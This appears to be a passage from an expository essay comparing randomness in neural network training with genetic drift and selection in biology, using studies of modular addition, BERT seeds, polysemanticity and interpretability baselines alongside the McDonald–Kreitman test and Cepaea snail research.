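He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain how initial weights can determine which frequency each neuron learns. They trained a network with 512 hidden neurons on the complete addition table modulo 23, which has 11 distinct frequencies. Each neuron's random initial weights contain a mixture of all 11, but only one remains by the end of training. It tends to be a frequency that was large at the start and whose incoming and outgoing weights were already close to the alignment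 needed for the network's method of addition.

A small lead is enough because a frequency grows faster the larger it is. Suppose the growth rate is proportional to the square of the size, which is roughly true if each neuron squares its input. If two well-aligned frequencies start at sizes 1 and 0.9, the second is only at about 8 when the first reaches 100.

The network as a whole hardly varies from run to run, although its individual neurons do. If each neuron ends up with one of 11 frequencies independently of the others, a network with 10 neurons will miss about four frequencies on average, while one with 512 neurons will almost certainly have them all. He and colleagues found all 11 in their 512-neuron network. The transformers in the earlier study also had 512 hidden neurons but ended with only three to five frequencies out of 56, so their neurons' frequencies cannot have been independent.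 A likely reason is that all the neurons receive the input numbers through the same trained table of values.

### Clocks and pizzas

Networks can also differ in their method. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add modulo 59. The Clock, their name for the method that Nanda and colleagues found, adds two angles, which requires multiplying the coordinates of the two points on the circle. Some of their networks instead used a method they call the Pizza, which takes the point halfway between the two points. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can tell the answer from the slice of the circle that contains the midpoint. This requires only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily compute.

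The Pizza works poorly for pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a circle of 12 numbers, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10. Networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies. When the researchers left one Pizza network with a single circle, it answered only 32.8% of pairs correctly.

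The network's design largely predicts which method it will use. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention from none (the network weights all inputs equally) to the normal amount. Networks with little attention used the Pizza and those with a lot used the Clock, with a sharp boundary between the two. Wider networks needed more attention to use the Clock. They also report that small changes to the initial weights can change the method, but the sharp boundary suggests that chance matters most for networks close to it.

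Many networks used neither. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others arranged them along a line or a more complicated curve, and nobody had yet worked out how these networks add.

One Pizza network contained six circles. Three of them alone gave 99.7% accuracy, while the other three alone gave 16.7%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the first three arose from favourable initial weights and that the second three formed early in training to handle the pairs that the first three got wrong. The penalty on large weights would later have made the second three unimportant without removing them. If so, they are vestigial, as Saphra imagined some attention heads might be.

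### Unequal odds

The alternatives are not always equally likely. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) studied a broader set of tasks that includes modular addition. In their main example, a network receives two rearrangements of five objects, each one of 120 possibilities, and has to name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

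The networks solve this by turning each rearrangement into a matrix, a square table of numbers. Multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. Mathematicians call such a system a representation. Six basic representations are useful for this task, and a network can use one or more of them. In modular addition, the basic representations correspond to the frequencies.

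Across 50 seeds, networks most often learned two representations, usually the "sign", a single number that records whether a rearrangement takes an odd or even number of swaps, and the "standard" representation, which uses four-by-four matrices. Three others appeared less often, at similar rates, and the largest never appeared, though zero out of 50 is compatible with a chance of up to about 6% per run. Chughtai and colleagues also trained networks on seven groups of operations, with four seeds each. Every network used the same general method, but the representations varied. They call this evidence for weak universality (shared principles) and against strong universality (identical features in every network).

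No relabelling turns the sign representation into the standard one, so there was no reason to expect networks to learn them equally often. More surprisingly, networks did not always learn the better solution more often. A close relative of the standard representation uses matrices of the same size and performs better for a given total size of the weights, yet the networks learned it less often. This resembles the arrival of the frequent in RNA, where a common shape can prevail over a fitter one.

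*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) proves that the initial weights determine which representation wins and that, with a uniform initialisation, each useful representation is equally likely to win. Chughtai and colleagues' counts are far from equal. The proof analyses the competition between representations assuming that their incoming and outgoing weights are already aligned. In real training, alignment and competition happen at the same time, and some representations may align faster than others.

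### The same score with different behaviour

In these small tasks, the networks differ inside but give the same answers. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found a difference that would matter to a user. They further trained 100 copies of BERT, which had already learned from large amounts of text, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test.

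McCoy and colleagues then used a second test, on which comparing words is misleading. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", although both sentences contain the same words. Accuracy on such examples ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes two groups among the 100 copies, one that made some use of grammar and one that relied on little more than which words were present. Juneja and others later found that the two groups lie in separate regions of low loss. The copies differed only in the batches they received and in the initial weights of a small final layer that turns BERT's output into a judgement. Because both varied between copies, the experiment can't show which of them decided a copy's strategy.

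Some of the measured difference between seeds comes from the choice of test examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 training runs for each of two sizes of BERT on recognising paraphrases. The smaller model's error rate on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs. With an unlimited supply of test sentences, the estimated figure was only 0.21 points, so most of the variation came from which sentences were in the test set. The best 15% of runs on one set of sentences were only 0.09 points better than average on another. For the larger model, the two standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so most of its variation came from real differences between the trained networks. The range that McCoy and colleagues found is far too wide to come from the choice of test sentences.

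### One neuron for two features

Researchers often find polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features. The usual explanation is that the data contain more features than the network has neurons, so some neurons have to represent more than one. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues show that polysemanticity can also arise by chance when there are enough neurons for every feature, and they call this incidental polysemanticity.

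Their simplest model has n features and m hidden neurons. Each input contains exactly one feature, and the network has to reproduce it after passing it through the hidden layer. The same weights carry each feature into the hidden layer and out again, output neurons are ReLUs, and training includes a penalty on the absolute values of the weights. A neuron comes to serve two features as follows:

1. Each feature starts with small random weights to all m neurons, and one of these weights is by chance the largest.
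2. Training increases a feature's weights in proportion to their size, while the penalty reduces all of them by the same amount. The large ones grow and the small ones shrink until only one is left, usually the one that was largest at the start.
3. Two features have their largest initial weight on the same neuron with probability 1/m.
4. If the two weights have the same sign, each feature also triggers the output for the other. This raises the loss, and training separates them. If the signs are opposite, one feature drives the neuron up and the other drives it down. The wrong output then receives a negative sum, which its ReLU replaces with zero, so sharing does no harm.

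There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, and half of the coincidences are harmless, so the expected number of shared neurons is roughly

n(n − 1)/4m

With 256 features and 256 neurons, the formula gives an expected number of about 64. With 4,096 neurons, or 16 per feature, it still gives about 4. Simulations over this range agreed fairly well with the formula. Reducing the expected number to one would take about 16,000 neurons.

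Sharing is neutral in this model because a network with a shared neuron has the same loss and penalty as a network without one. The initial weights determine which pairs of features share a neuron. But sharing is neutral only because the two features never appear together. If both were present, their effects on the neuron would cancel and the network would output neither. In data where features often occur together, sharing would raise the loss, so we would expect less of it.

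None of these steps requires gradient noise, although Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons' activity can also lead to sharing. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that researchers cannot tell why a neuron is polysemantic from its responses alone. To demonstrate a shortage of neurons, they would have to recover more features from a layer than it has neurons.

### Copying a network partway through training

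Researchers can separate the two sources of chance by holding one fixed and changing the other. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), by Jonathan Frankle and colleagues, introduced a way to do this at any point in training. They train a network for some number of steps, make two copies, and finish training the copies with different data orders. They then measure the error along the straight line between the copies' final weights. The copies ended in the same region if the error stays level along the line, and in separate regions if it rises. By making the copies at different times, researchers can find out when in training the region is settled.

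According to *Model Merging* (2026), Frankle and colleagues found that standard image classifiers pass this point early in training. From then on, different data orders lead to the same region. Copies made before it can end in different regions even though they have the same initial weights, so in these networks the outcome depends on the first batches as well as the initial weights.

The straight-line test can count two networks as separate even when a path of zero loss connects them. In the two-weight network, such a path connects (1, 1) and (4, 0.25), but the loss is about 0.32m at (2.5, 0.625), halfway along the straight line between them. Two networks that pass the test can still differ, because noise can affect where each one ends within the region.

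In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) slightly disturbed one of two otherwise identical training runs to test how small a difference could separate them. Early in training, even an extremely small disturbance reliably made the runs diverge, but this sensitivity faded quickly as training went on. The runs diverged in both their weights and their hidden activity. Kwok and colleagues also compared the weights after putting the two networks' neurons in matching order.

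Training itself amplified the disturbance that separated the runs. Gradient noise did not separate them, because both runs had the same noise to begin with. Training the two-weight network also amplifies disturbances near (0, 0). From (0.001, 0.001), gradient descent leads to (1, 1). Subtracting 0.002 from both weights moves the start to (−0.001, −0.001), and the run ends at (−1, −1) instead. With m = 1 and a step size of 0.01, the weights in the first run reach 0.5 after about 320 steps, and subtracting 0.002 then does not change which branch the run ends on. A disturbance at that point would have to be about 500 times as large as at the start to change the branch.

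Real networks may also be sensitive for other reasons, with similar practical consequences. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that small events early in training can push a model strongly in a direction from which it cannot recover. For the neurons that He and colleagues studied, a researcher could predict the likely winner from a few measurements of the initial weights. But when a tiny disturbance can change the outcome, no rough description of the initial weights will predict it, even though they may still determine it.

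### Founders rather than drift

These experiments count against drift as an explanation for the larger differences between runs. When a population of constant size with a steady supply of neutral mutations splits in two, the halves will on average diverge as much over the next thousand generations whether the split happens early or late. Copies of a network made late in training, however, stay in the same region. The random walks that Pashakhanloo and Koulakov studied continue late in training, but they only rotate the hidden activity and don't take the network to a different solution.

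A closer biological model is the founding of a new population by a few individuals. Lamotte used it to explain why *Cepaea* snails in similar places differ in colour. A colony founded by five snails starts with ten copies of each gene. A variant that makes up 10% of the copies in the source population has a 35% chance of being absent from all five founders. The founding also reduces heterozygosity by a tenth on average, about as much as 2,100 generations of drift would in a population of 10,000.

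Chance remains important for a few generations while the colony is small, then changes it only slowly. If the colony doubles in size each generation, it will lose about 19% of its heterozygosity in total, and more than half of that loss happens at the founding. The early batches in the copying experiments correspond to these first few generations.

The comparison suits modular addition and incidental polysemanticity, where the initial weights decide between alternatives that are equally good or nearly so. But it doesn't fit what happens next. A founding group may lack a variant, and the colony will then not have it unless mutation or migration supplies it. In the study by He and colleagues, a neuron starts with every frequency, and the largest one wins because it grows fastest. A neutral variant in a colony gets no advantage from being common.

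A better match would require the founding to be followed by selection that favours whichever variant is already common. Chance among the founders would give one variant a small lead, and selection would then spread that variant until it replaced the others. If two variants are equally common in the source population and benefit equally from being common, each has the same chance of winning. The outcome is then as unpredictable as under neutral drift, although drift has almost no effect after the founding.

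The BERT experiment fits less well because all 100 copies started with the same pretrained weights, like colonies with nearly identical founders, and still ended far apart. The difference must come from the small final layer, which was new in each copy, or from the data order. Researchers could use Frankle's method to separate these possibilities by giving some copies the same final layer but different data orders, and others different final layers but the same data order.

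### What recurs in every run

Other evidence suggests that separately trained networks end up much alike. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to Pythia, a family of openly available language models, bringing the total to ten seeds at each of five sizes. The models' hidden activity, their scores on language tasks, and the way their weights changed during training were largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions.

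Trott describes a study by Fehlauer and others that compared these models' predictions at different stages of training. At first the models gave every word a similar probability. Their predictions then quickly converged, diverged for a while and, in the larger models, slowly converged again. Trott saw the same pattern in the probability the models gave to "I gave him the ball" relative to "I gave the ball to him". The predictions plausibly converge early because all the models first learn how common each word and pair of words is. The larger models might converge again later because they reach similar general accounts of the language, though Trott presents this as speculation.

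Trott writes that runs with different seeds received the data in the same order, but *PolyPythias* describes runs with different data orders. If the order was the same, that might explain part of the agreement between runs. If both the order and the initial weights changed, the models became alike despite both sources of chance.

In modular addition too, networks that look different may have much in common. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks both use an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. Neurons that share a frequency favour answers at regular intervals. In one Pizza network, for example, the neurons with frequency 15 favour answers about 59/15 = 3.93 apart. Each frequency rules out different answers, and together they leave only one.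 Whether the Clock and the Pizza count as one method or two therefore depends on how detailed the description is.

Some evidence of convergence is weaker than it appears. The BERT copies scored within 1.2 percentage points of each other on the standard test, even though some used grammar and others did not. Similarity in hidden activity can also be a poor guide to whether two networks compute the same function, as Theiss and colleagues showed. Language models would be expected to agree on ordinary text if they all fit the same data well, and that agreement doesn't show how they behave on unusual text.

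Chance cannot explain what every run has in common. Random initial weights can explain why one network uses frequency 14 and another uses frequency 2, but not why all five of Nanda and colleagues' networks added numbers by treating them as rotations around circles. If each run had had a 50% chance of using some other method, all five would have used circles only about 3% of the time.

A feature that appears in every run doesn't necessarily lower the loss. It may belong to a function with a large neutral space, or it may come from the network's design, as the Clock and the Pizza largely do. It may also come from the learning rule. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compared several rules on addition modulo 31, and a network trained with one of them relied on more frequencies than the reference network. Repeating a run with new seeds changes neither the design nor the learning rule, so it cannot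 show which features depend on them.

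## How to tell a neutral feature from a selected one

Kimura's neutral theory is useful even to biologists who doubt it, because it predicts what DNA would look like if positive selection had played almost no part in shaping it. They can treat the theory as a null hypothesis and reject it only if the data differ from its predictions by more than chance would explain. The size of the difference then indicates how much selection shaped the DNA. A researcher needs a similar prediction to decide whether a feature of a trained network is neutral.

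### Two ratios that should be equal

When a prediction about a single quantity fails, it is easy to blame an assumption instead of the theory. Francisco Ayala and colleagues measured heterozygosity in wild fruit flies and did not find the value that neutral theory predicted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jack King replied that many of the model's assumptions could be responsible. One such assumption is the population size. With a mutation rate of 0.00001, the formula gives a heterozygosity of 29% for a population of 10,000 and 80% for one of 100,000, so a biologist who doesn't know the effective population size can make the theory fit a wide range of results.

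*Adaptive protein evolution at the Adh locus in Drosophila* (McDonald and Kreitman, 1991) avoided this problem by comparing two kinds of mutation in the same gene. Cells read a gene in groups of three letters, called codons. Because 61 codons encode only 20 amino acids, some mutations change a codon without changing the protein. Biologists call these mutations silent, or synonymous, and use them as a neutral reference for mutations that do change the protein.

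The gene encodes alcohol dehydrogenase, an enzyme that breaks down alcohol. McDonald and Kreitman used 30 sequences of it from three species of fruit fly. Some sites differed between species but not within them, while others varied within a species. Booker, Jackson and Keightley (2017), in *Detecting positive selection in the genome*, give the counts:

| | Fixed differences between species | Variable sites within species |
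|---|---|---|
| Protein-changing | 7 | 2 |
| Silent | 17 | 42 |

The ratio of protein-changing to silent sites is 7/17, or 0.41, between species, but only 2/42, or 0.05, within them.

Under neutral theory, the ratio of protein-changing to silent differences should be the same within a species as between species. Suppose silent mutations arise at rate μₛ and protein-changing ones at rate μₙ, and a fraction f of the protein-changing ones are neutral while purifying selection removes the rest. Two species that separated t generations ago will differ by about 2μₛt silent substitutions and 2fμₙt protein-changing ones. Population size affects the amount of variation within a species, but it affects both kinds of site equally. The expected ratio is therefore fμₙ/μₛ in both cases, and the two ratios can be compared without knowing the population size, the mutation rates or the time since the species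 separated.

Positive selection raises the ratio between species. A beneficial mutation spreads quickly, so biologists seldom catch it while it is still variable, but once fixed it remains as a difference between species. At the ratio found within species, 17 silent differences should come with 17 × 2/42, or about 0.8, protein-changing ones. There are 7, so about 6 are in excess. The general formula for the share of protein-changing differences that selection fixed is

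α = 1 − (Dₛ × Pₙ)/(Dₙ × Pₛ)

where D counts fixed differences, P counts variable sites, and the subscripts n and s stand for protein-changing and silent. Here α is 88%. If the true ratios were equal, a table with the same totals would contain 7 or more protein-changing differences only about 0.7% of the time. The estimate of α is less secure than the evidence for selection, because it depends on just two variable sites. With four instead of two, it would be 77%.

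The ratio can also be lower between species than within them, which *Practical Approaches for Detecting Selection in Microbial Genomes* interprets as a sign of purifying selection. Slightly harmful mutations can persist for a while at low frequency, where they count as variation, but they rarely become fixed. They can therefore hide adaptation and even make α negative. Booker and colleagues describe estimates of α for the house mouse and the brown rat that were 0.32 using variation in mice and −0.29 using variation in rats, although both calculations used the same differences between the two species. They attribute the negative value to a recent collapse in the rat population, which made slightly harmful mutations more common.

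The test detects a departure from a particular model, and positive selection is only one possible cause. A more realistic null hypothesis is not always more useful for testing. Ohta's nearly neutral theory may fit the data better than Kimura's neutral theory, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that biologists have had much more trouble finding outcomes that only the nearly neutral theory predicts.

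### Snails that could be yellow for two reasons

If most *Cepaea* snails in a field are yellow, the reason may be that yellow shells are harder for birds to see there, or that the few snails that first reached the field were mostly yellow. Both explanations fit the observation, and biologists argued about them so fiercely in the 1950s and 1960s that the historian William Provine called the dispute "The Great Snail Debate".

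Arthur Cain and Philip Sheppard, who defended selection, looked for correlations between the snails' appearance and their background, as would be expected if birds ate the snails that stood out. The correlations they found were noisy, so drift could still have had a part. Lamotte, who also accepted that camouflage mattered, compared populations of different sizes and found that small populations differed more from one another than large ones did. Drift predicts this pattern, while selection for camouflage gives no reason to expect it. If half the gene copies for shell colour are of one variant, drift typically changes that share by 5 percentage points in one generation in a population of 50, and by 0.5 points in a population of 5,000.

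Lamotte needed many populations that were easy to count and differed in size. Ronald Fisher and E.B. Ford had less suitable data for the scarlet tiger moth, which they chose because its populations were small, so drift should have been strong. They argued in 1947 that the frequencies of its variants changed too much from year to year for drift to explain, and changed as much in large populations as in small ones. Sewall Wright replied that they had no population sizes for the years with the significant changes, when the populations might have shrunk. He added that evidence against drift would not be evidence for selection, since migration could have caused the same changes.

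A single snail population or trained network is not enough to show whether a feature is neutral or selected. Lamotte's evidence came from comparing populations in which the effects of chance differed in strength. Researchers can make similar comparisons in training by changing the batch size, which alters the strength of chance, and can repeat each run as many times as their resources allow.

### What a random network can be compared with

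The most common null hypothesis for a trained network is a network of the same design with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for making this comparison routine. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. They found areas that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number.

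The paper reproduces the error by running 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT model with random weights. Several components of the model's hidden activity correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on that activity beat chance. Correcting for the number of comparisons removes the correlations. The correction does not rule out results that are well above chance but no better than those from a random network, which is the harder problem.

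*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found this problem with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a concept. There are too many features to check by hand, so a language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description of it. The language model then uses the description to judge whether the highlighted words in other passages activate the feature. The score is the probability that it ranks a correctly highlighted passage above an incorrectly highlighted one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

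Heap and colleagues compared five versions of Pythia models:

- the trained model
- a model with all weights replaced by random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights in each matrix
- the same, but with the trained vectors for individual tokens kept
- the model as it was before training
- a control that used the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared

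The models had between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. Heap and colleagues trained the autoencoders on 100 million tokens and scored 100 features from each. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to 0.5. The trained and randomised scores differed more in the smallest model.

A randomised model can get a high interpretability score because it still carries information about the word it received. In one such model, for example, a feature responded to the word "small", which is easy to describe and recognise. In trained models, the features in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of words, and some of these broader features also had accurate descriptions. A measure of how many different tokens activated each feature therefore separated the trained from the randomised models better than the interpretability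 score did. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score does not establish that autoencoders find more in trained models, not that they find nothing more.

Features can also look interpretable when the method used to find them is partly random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) applied autoencoders to trained language models but kept parts of each autoencoder at or near their random initial values. These autoencoders scored almost the same as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 versus 0.90) and on a test of editing the model's knowledge (0.73 versus 0.72). In a separate test with artificial data containing 3,200 known features, three of four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. An interpretable feature may therefore reveal little about how the language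 model represents information.

Other measures do distinguish trained networks from random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched three language models for 175 features. When it searched randomly initialised versions of the same models, it found none of the features in two of them and 11 in the third. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) examined a direction in hidden activity that encodes how common each word is. This direction was practically absent from Pythia models before training and present after a few thousand steps.

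Comparing a trained network with random-weight models can show that a feature comes from training, but training also produces neutral features. For example, a network that adds numbers using frequency 14 had no clean representation of that frequency before training, but other frequencies work equally well. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) describes its random-weight models as a reference for what training adds beyond the network's architecture, tokenizer, and fitted readout. It explicitly does not treat them as a statistical null hypothesis.

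A closer counterpart to neutral theory would predict what ordinary training produces when the loss does not favour a feature. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several alternatives to a fully random network, including networks trained on shuffled labels. Shuffling removes the true relation between inputs and labels but leaves the training procedure unchanged, so a feature that still appears cannot depend on that relation. Other options are to randomise only one block of layers or to use a partly trained network. Twenty networks drawn from the null hypothesis can be enough for the comparison. If the real network gives a stronger result than all 20, the p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05.

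In simple cases, theory can supply the prediction, as with the formula n(n − 1)/4m for neurons that share features by accident. Symmetry provides other examples. If two solutions are mirror images of each other and the initial weights favour neither, each should appear in half of all runs. The chance that one particular solution appears in at least nine out of ten runs is about 1%, so that result would suggest that something had broken the symmetry.

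### Counting the feature before and after training

The simplest of three tests is to train many networks with different seeds and compare how often a feature occurs before and after training. If the feature becomes more common, training favours it, but not necessarily because of its effect on the loss.

A feature that does not affect the loss can still become more common during training, which makes it hard to tell from a selected one. The single neuron described earlier trains only to answer "yes" to the input 1, so its answer to the input 2 does not affect the training loss. Yet about 70% of neurons that stop training as soon as they answer 1 correctly also answer "yes" to 2, compared with 50% of random neurons. The increase occurs because most weights that give "yes" for 1 also give "yes" for 2.

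A similar effect in biology is what John Gillespie called genetic draft, in which neutral variants spread because they happen to lie next to a beneficial mutation. The neuron's output for input 2 changes along with its output for input 1 because both depend on the same two weights.

The conclusion also depends on which random networks are used for comparison. Among random neurons that answer 1 correctly, about 90% answer "yes" to 2. Training seems to favour "yes" if the baseline is all random neurons, but "no" if the baseline is only those that fit the data. The second baseline is better for finding out what training adds beyond fitting the data, but it is much harder to use for large networks because random weights almost never fit.

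Tracking each run shows more than counting how many networks have a feature before and after training. If the share is 30% both times, every run may have kept what it started with, or as many runs may have gained the feature as lost it. In the first case, the initial weights determine which networks have the feature. In the second, researchers would have to look for a cause in the batches or in the way the loss changes the weights.

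### Training without gradient noise

A second test removes gradient noise by using full-batch training, which computes every gradient from the whole training set. Runs with the same data can then differ only because of their initial weights or other random choices, such as dropout. If a feature is just as common without gradient noise, the noise is not needed to produce it.

Jonas Geiping and colleagues used this control in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021) to test whether image classifiers need gradient noise to do well on new images, as many researchers had thought. Full-batch training matched SGD, but only after they adjusted the training procedure and added an explicit penalty to replace an effect of small batches. So gradient noise is not essential for good performance, although it may have a useful effect that researchers would otherwise have to add by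 hand. Nanda and colleagues also used full batches when they trained networks on modular addition, and runs with different seeds still ended with different frequencies.

Changing the batch size can also change the number of training steps. For example, 100 passes through 50,000 examples take 50,000 steps with batches of 100, but only 100 steps with full-batch training. A feature may therefore be missing from the full-batch network only because that network has had too little training. It is fairer to compare networks after the same number of steps, or at the same loss.

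Step size needs its own comparison because it can favour some solutions even without noise. In the two-weight network with loss ½(uv − 1)², a small distance from the curve uv = 1 is multiplied at each step by

1 − η(u² + v²)

With step size η, a network can settle only where u² + v² is less than 2/η. Above that limit, every step overshoots the curve of solutions and lands further away on the other side. With a step size of 0.1 the limit is 20, so the network can stay at (4, 0.25), where u² + v² is 16.06. With a step size of 0.2 the limit is 10, so the network can settle only at a flatter solution. The full gradient alone produces these flatter solutions here, though a researcher who saw them at larger step sizes might attribute them to noise.

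Varying both the step size and the batch size helps to separate the effects of gradient noise from those of overshooting. In simple models that treat gradient noise as temperature, the strength of the noise depends on the step size divided by the batch size. If noise causes a feature, doubling the batch size should have roughly the same effect as halving the step size, provided that training lasts long enough. If overshooting causes it, the step size will matter even with full batches.

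A feature that disappears without noise may not be a product of drift, since noise can also push a network in a consistent direction. To tell which is happening, researchers can copy a network after its loss has levelled off and train the copies on different batches. The copies will move apart in unpredictable directions under drift, as in Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's network, but will all move in the same direction under noise-induced selection, as when label noise moves the two-weight network towards (1, 1).

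### Suppressing a feature while the network learns

Ornithologists had a natural version of the third test. The tawny-flanked prinia, an African bird, lays eggs with elaborate markings that differ from one female to the next. European scientists first explained the markings as camouflage. Charles Swynnerton suggested instead that they help the bird tell its own eggs from those that the parasitic cuckoo finch lays in its nests. In *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, Saphra describes how birds with such markings spread to islands without these parasites, and the markings became less intricate over many generations. This is strong evidence for Swynnerton's explanation, since the feature faded after its supposed cause had gone.

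In networks, researchers can remove a feature and see whether training reaches the same loss without it. Chen, Saphra and colleagues did this by penalising BERT's attention between grammatical neighbours, which raised the loss and left the models poor at grammar. When they rewarded this attention in other runs, the pattern appeared earlier, and so did the jump in grammatical ability that normally follows it.

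Both experiments support the idea that the pattern helps BERT learn grammar. They are better evidence than the comparison of 25 finished models, where the strength of the pattern did not correlate with performance. Saphra suggests that the pattern may have varied too little among those models for its effect to show.

A higher loss after suppression does not prove that the feature was useful, because the penalty may have prevented the network from learning something else. A control could apply an equally strong penalty to attention between other pairs of words. If the loss rose by the same amount, the effect would not be specific to the grammatical pattern. The length of the suppression also matters, since Saphra reports that suppressing the pattern briefly at the start of training improved the model, while longer suppression damaged it.

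If suppressing a feature during training leaves the loss unchanged, the network can reach that loss without it. The feature may still have arisen in ordinary training because it lowered the loss sooner than the alternatives did. In modular addition, networks would probably do as well without frequency 14, because other frequencies can replace it. Preventing them from using any frequency at all would be a much more severe restriction. The result therefore depends on how broadly the researcher defines the feature.

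### Why removing a part afterwards is not enough

Ablating part of a trained network tests whether the network now depends on that part. It cannot show why the part arose, because dependence can develop after the part appears or along with it. Each of Nanda and colleagues' networks failed without its own frequencies, although the other networks had always worked without them. Biologists face the same problem when they disable a gene. Yeast's proton pump does not work without the protein Vma11, but the ancestors of fungi had a working pump before that protein existed.

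An ablation that does no damage is just as hard to interpret. Another part of the network may take over the feature's function, as in self-repair, or the feature may have been useful only earlier in training. Saphra compares the second case to webbing that helps an animal glide before its descendants evolve wings.

The tests therefore give different information:

| Test | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
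|---|---|---|
| Count the feature before and after training | Whether training makes it more common | Whether it lowers the loss or comes along with something that does |
| Vary batch size and step size | Whether gradient noise contributes | Whether the noise acts as drift or has a direction |
| Suppress it during training | Whether training reaches the same loss without it | Whether the suppression had side effects |
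| Ablate it afterwards | Whether the finished network depends on it | Why it arose |

### Selection among changes that seem silent

All of these tests depend on an assumption about what counts as neutral, and biologists have had to revise theirs. Selection can favour one silent mutation over another, though usually only weakly. These mutations had seemed an ideal reference because they leave the protein unchanged. But many organisms use some codons much more often than others for the same amino acid. The molecules that read the common codons may be more plentiful, which can make protein production faster or more accurate.

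Weak selection of this kind can mislead the McDonald–Kreitman test. Suppose a set of genes has 20 protein-changing and 100 silent differences between species, and 10 protein-changing and 50 silent variable sites within a species. The ratios are equal, so α is zero. Now suppose selection on codons had reduced the silent differences to 60 and the silent variable sites to 45. It would reduce the differences more because slightly harmful mutations can persist as variation within a species without becoming fixed. α would then be 33%, so a third of the protein changes would look adaptive when none were. Booker and colleagues point out that this kind of selection is most common in species with large effective populations.

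Shen, Zhang and colleagues made a much stronger claim in *Synonymous mutations in representative yeast genes are mostly strongly non-neutral* (2022). They created thousands of yeast strains, each with a single mutation in one of 21 genes, and measured how well the strains grew. About three quarters of the silent mutations significantly reduced fitness, and overall their effects were similar to those of protein-changing mutations. If this were true of organisms in general, silent mutations would be a poor neutral reference.

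Kruglyak and colleagues replied in *Insufficient evidence for non-neutrality of synonymous mutations* (2023) that the experiment lacked adequate controls. The mutant strains might have grown differently from the comparison strain for reasons other than the silent mutations, such as side effects of how the researchers made the strains. The claim is also hard to reconcile with comparisons of natural genomes, in which silent sites usually change faster than protein-changing ones. If both kinds of mutation were equally harmful, purifying selection should slow change equally at both kinds of site. Codon preference is a well-supported reason for caution, but strong selection on most silent mutations remains doubtful.

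Selection can act on differences that do not change the loss, just as it can act on mutations that do not change a protein. For example, a weight penalty or label noise favours the weights (1, 1) over (4, 0.25), although both compute the same function. Before using equal-loss solutions as a neutral reference, one should therefore also compare their weight sizes, sharpness, and any other quantity that the training procedure affects.

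A difference in one of these quantities may still be effectively neutral if the run is too short for the penalty or the noise to have much effect.

### Biological tests without a counterpart

The McDonald–Kreitman test compares differences that have become fixed with variation that has not. A single training run has no such variation, because it has only one set of weights at a time. Researchers can create some by copying a network during training, as Frankle and colleagues did, but the copies do not compete and none replaces the others. Copies made early in training also diverge for different reasons from copies made late, so researchers cannot simply treat the two as equivalent to old and recent differences.

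Some changes to a network could serve as the equivalent of silent mutations, such as the rotations in Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's network. One could measure how far copies of a network move apart through such rotations and compare this with how far they move apart in a direction that might affect the loss. But the biological test works because the mutation rates cancel when one ratio is compared with the other. Gradient noise varies in strength between directions and changes as the weights move, so it might not cancel in the same way.

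To judge whether a complex feature evolved neutrally, Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues recommend comparing it with simpler versions in related species and, ideally, reconstructing its ancestors. Separately trained networks cannot readily be compared in this way, because they have no common ancestor with an earlier form of the feature. Within one run, however, researchers can save the weights at any step, so they do not have to infer the ancestors as biologists do. They can also restart training from just before a feature appeared and repeat the next stage many times with different batches.

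Biologists have only recently begun to get records comparable to a network's saved weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions work by Vince Buffalo and Graham Coop on whole genomes sampled at many points in time, which can reveal lasting trends that drift is unlikely to produce. Saved weights could reveal such trends too, but only if researchers knew how large a trend chance alone would produce. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov could calculate this for a small linear network. The calculation for an attention head in a large language model would need to account for noise that changes throughout training and for all the other parts learning at the same time.
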